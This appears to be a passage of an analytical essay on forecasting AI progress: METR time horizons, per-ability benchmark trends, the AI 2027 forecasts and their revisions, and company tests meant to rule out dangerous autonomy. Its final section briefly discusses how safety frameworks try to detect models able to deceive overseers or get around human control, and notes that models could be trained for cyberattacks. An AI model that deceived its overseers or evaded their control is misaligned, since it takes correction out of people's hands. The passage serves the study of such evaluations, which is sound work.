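| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on newer and longer tasks |

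The time horizon measures reasoning and agentic skill together. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that longer tasks will need the two in about the same proportions, or that both will keep improving fast enough to sustain the trend.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written after METR updated its tests in January 2026, makes the more specific assumption that the fast pace comes from rapid growth in reinforcement learning. It expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizable part of companies' computing budgets. According to Faisal, the pace in November was still ten times a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown hadn't begun.

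The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results under various assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts, and including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, even the doubling time could be wrong.

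Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard to reach, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. When METR compared reasoning models with chatbots, GPT-4o, o1-preview, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all had horizons between 9 and 27 minutes. In that range a small improvement lengthens the horizon a lot, so those comparisons may exaggerate how much reasoning training helped.

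Real jobs are also harder than METR's tasks. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, who would need longer than someone who already knows the project. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse when a task is messier or when people judge the work as a whole. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents much less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

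### Separate trends, separate dates

The four-ability model of benchmark scores gives a different date for each ability. In late August 2026, its creators extrapolated the trend among record-setting AI models on each ability over the previous year and a half.

| Ability | Best AI models in August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group of people | – |
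| Agentic capability | Level with a skilled generalist | Above a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzle-solving | Level with a skilled generalist | Level with an expert by spring 2027, above top performers by mid-2028 |

A forecaster who looked only at scientific reasoning would have expected expert agents by now. If a job requires all three abilities at an expert's level, the latest of the three dates determines when an agent could do it.

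The first row is partly a product of the tests, on which wide knowledge raises scores so much that every AI model since 2023 has scored above the human groups, including models that were poor at research. The dates for agentic capability depend on only a handful of measurements of people. In four of the model's ten runs, the estimates of the human groups' agentic capability were lower, and AI would soon pass all of them. The 95% ranges span several years.

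Extending each trend separately also assumes that no trend affects the others. If agents have improved quickly because reasoning did, a stall in reasoning would slow their progress too, and a forecast based only on the agent trend would not include that slowdown.

### Gaps between benchmarks and work

The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, describes how AI systems might take over AI research within a few years. One of the forecasts behind it estimated when agents would master RE-Bench, then added time for each gap between that benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases and working without quick feedback.

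Adding the times together assumes that developers close the gaps one after another. Three gaps that take 6, 8 and 10 months would then take two years in total, but only 10 months if developers can work on all three at once. Which estimate is more realistic depends on whether an AI needs one skill before it can practice the next.

The same forecasters' later AI Futures Model replaced the list of gaps with a threshold. It predicts when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. At first, the forecasters based this prediction on the time horizon they judged such an AI would need. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, and his estimate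 of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

The shorter requirement accounts for only about six months of this change, because going from a horizon of one year to three takes 1.6 doublings at four months each. Even a tenfold mistake about the required horizon would shift the date by only 13 months.

This makes gaps look quick to close, but only because the method treats each one as a multiple of the horizon. If the job also requires good judgment about what to build, and that judgment improves slowly, agents could reach a hundred-year horizon on well-specified tasks and still be unable to replace the engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it's unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

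They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They expect uplift minus one to keep doubling, so engineers who are 1.5 times as fast would next be twice as fast, then three times. Uplift has the advantage of reflecting gaps in agents' abilities, because an agent that writes good code but needs constant supervision doesn't save much time. But engineers still supply whatever the agent lacks, so uplift could rise for years without showing that agents can manage alone.

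In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates again in November. They cite METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company's research was progressing about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that roughly 80% of the speedup was due to AI. They calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

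They now expect that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their various methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of the methods extend a recent trend at the same few companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

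The forecast also depends on nothing else holding the research back. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Two weeks later, METR reported that models had failed to design a single useful evaluation. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. If AI research requires judgment as well as engineering, judgment could be the slow trend, as in the conjunctive example, and faster progress in engineering then wouldn't change the date.

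### How the forecasts have done

Most of AI 2027's numerical forecasts were too fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the metrics they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. For example, the scenario had agents reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. However, the forecasters calculated that the research speedup METR estimated in November was five months ahead of the scenario.

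Most other forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

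A METR researcher describes a similar experience in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The researcher published predictions for the year in mid-January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours. By February, the predictions about software engineering already looked much too conservative.

Forecasters overestimated agents on SWE-bench Verified at about the same time as they underestimated them on long software tasks. Even within software work, then, a single trend was not enough to predict how fast agents would improve.

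### Ruling out dangerous autonomy

Companies also rely on assumptions about dependence when they check whether a model could do serious harm without human help, for instance by running a cyberattack. Testing for this directly is slow and may be dangerous. An easier approach is to show that the model lacks a simpler ability that any dangerous agent would need.

Failing a test of a simpler ability shows that a model is harmless only if that ability is a prerequisite for being dangerous. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and 80% of the harmless ones fail the test. If the ability is a prerequisite, no dangerous model fails, so every model that fails is harmless. If the ability is only an enabler, and a fifth of dangerous models manage without it, then 2 dangerous models and 72 harmless ones fail. About 2.7% of the models that fail are therefore dangerous. That is lower than 10%, but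 a company that declared all 74 safe would be wrong about two of them.

Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, set a checkpoint for autonomy at software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This assumes that a model that can't do these tasks is unlikely to manage a research project that lasts months. The assumption is fairly safe, because such a project contains many tasks of that length.

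Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework relies more directly on reasoning. It looks for "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to work out how to get around human control, to detect models that might deceive their overseers. It's hard to see how a model could deceive people for long without reasoning about what they will notice, so reasoning is a plausible prerequisite for deliberate deception, even if the model doesn't write all of its reasoning down.

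Other kinds of harm may not require strong reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B, a weak reasoner, beat models that reason much better at text games after practice. Models can also practice breaking into computers, because a program can check whether an attack worked. A low score on a reasoning exam would therefore be poor evidence that a model trained for such attacks is harmless.

A model can also fail a test of the right ability because of how the company runs the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in Pimpale and colleagues' simple harness, and 62% in the best public one. Later training can matter just as much, as it did for Meta's small MobileLLM-R2. This is a particular problem for open models, because anyone can train them further after the company's tests.

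Companies are also running out of tests that the best models fail. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was already within Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour range, and Claude Opus 4.6's was beyond it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that, for a replacement test, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of writing the tasks. GPT-6 Astra can already finish some tasks longer than 32 hours.
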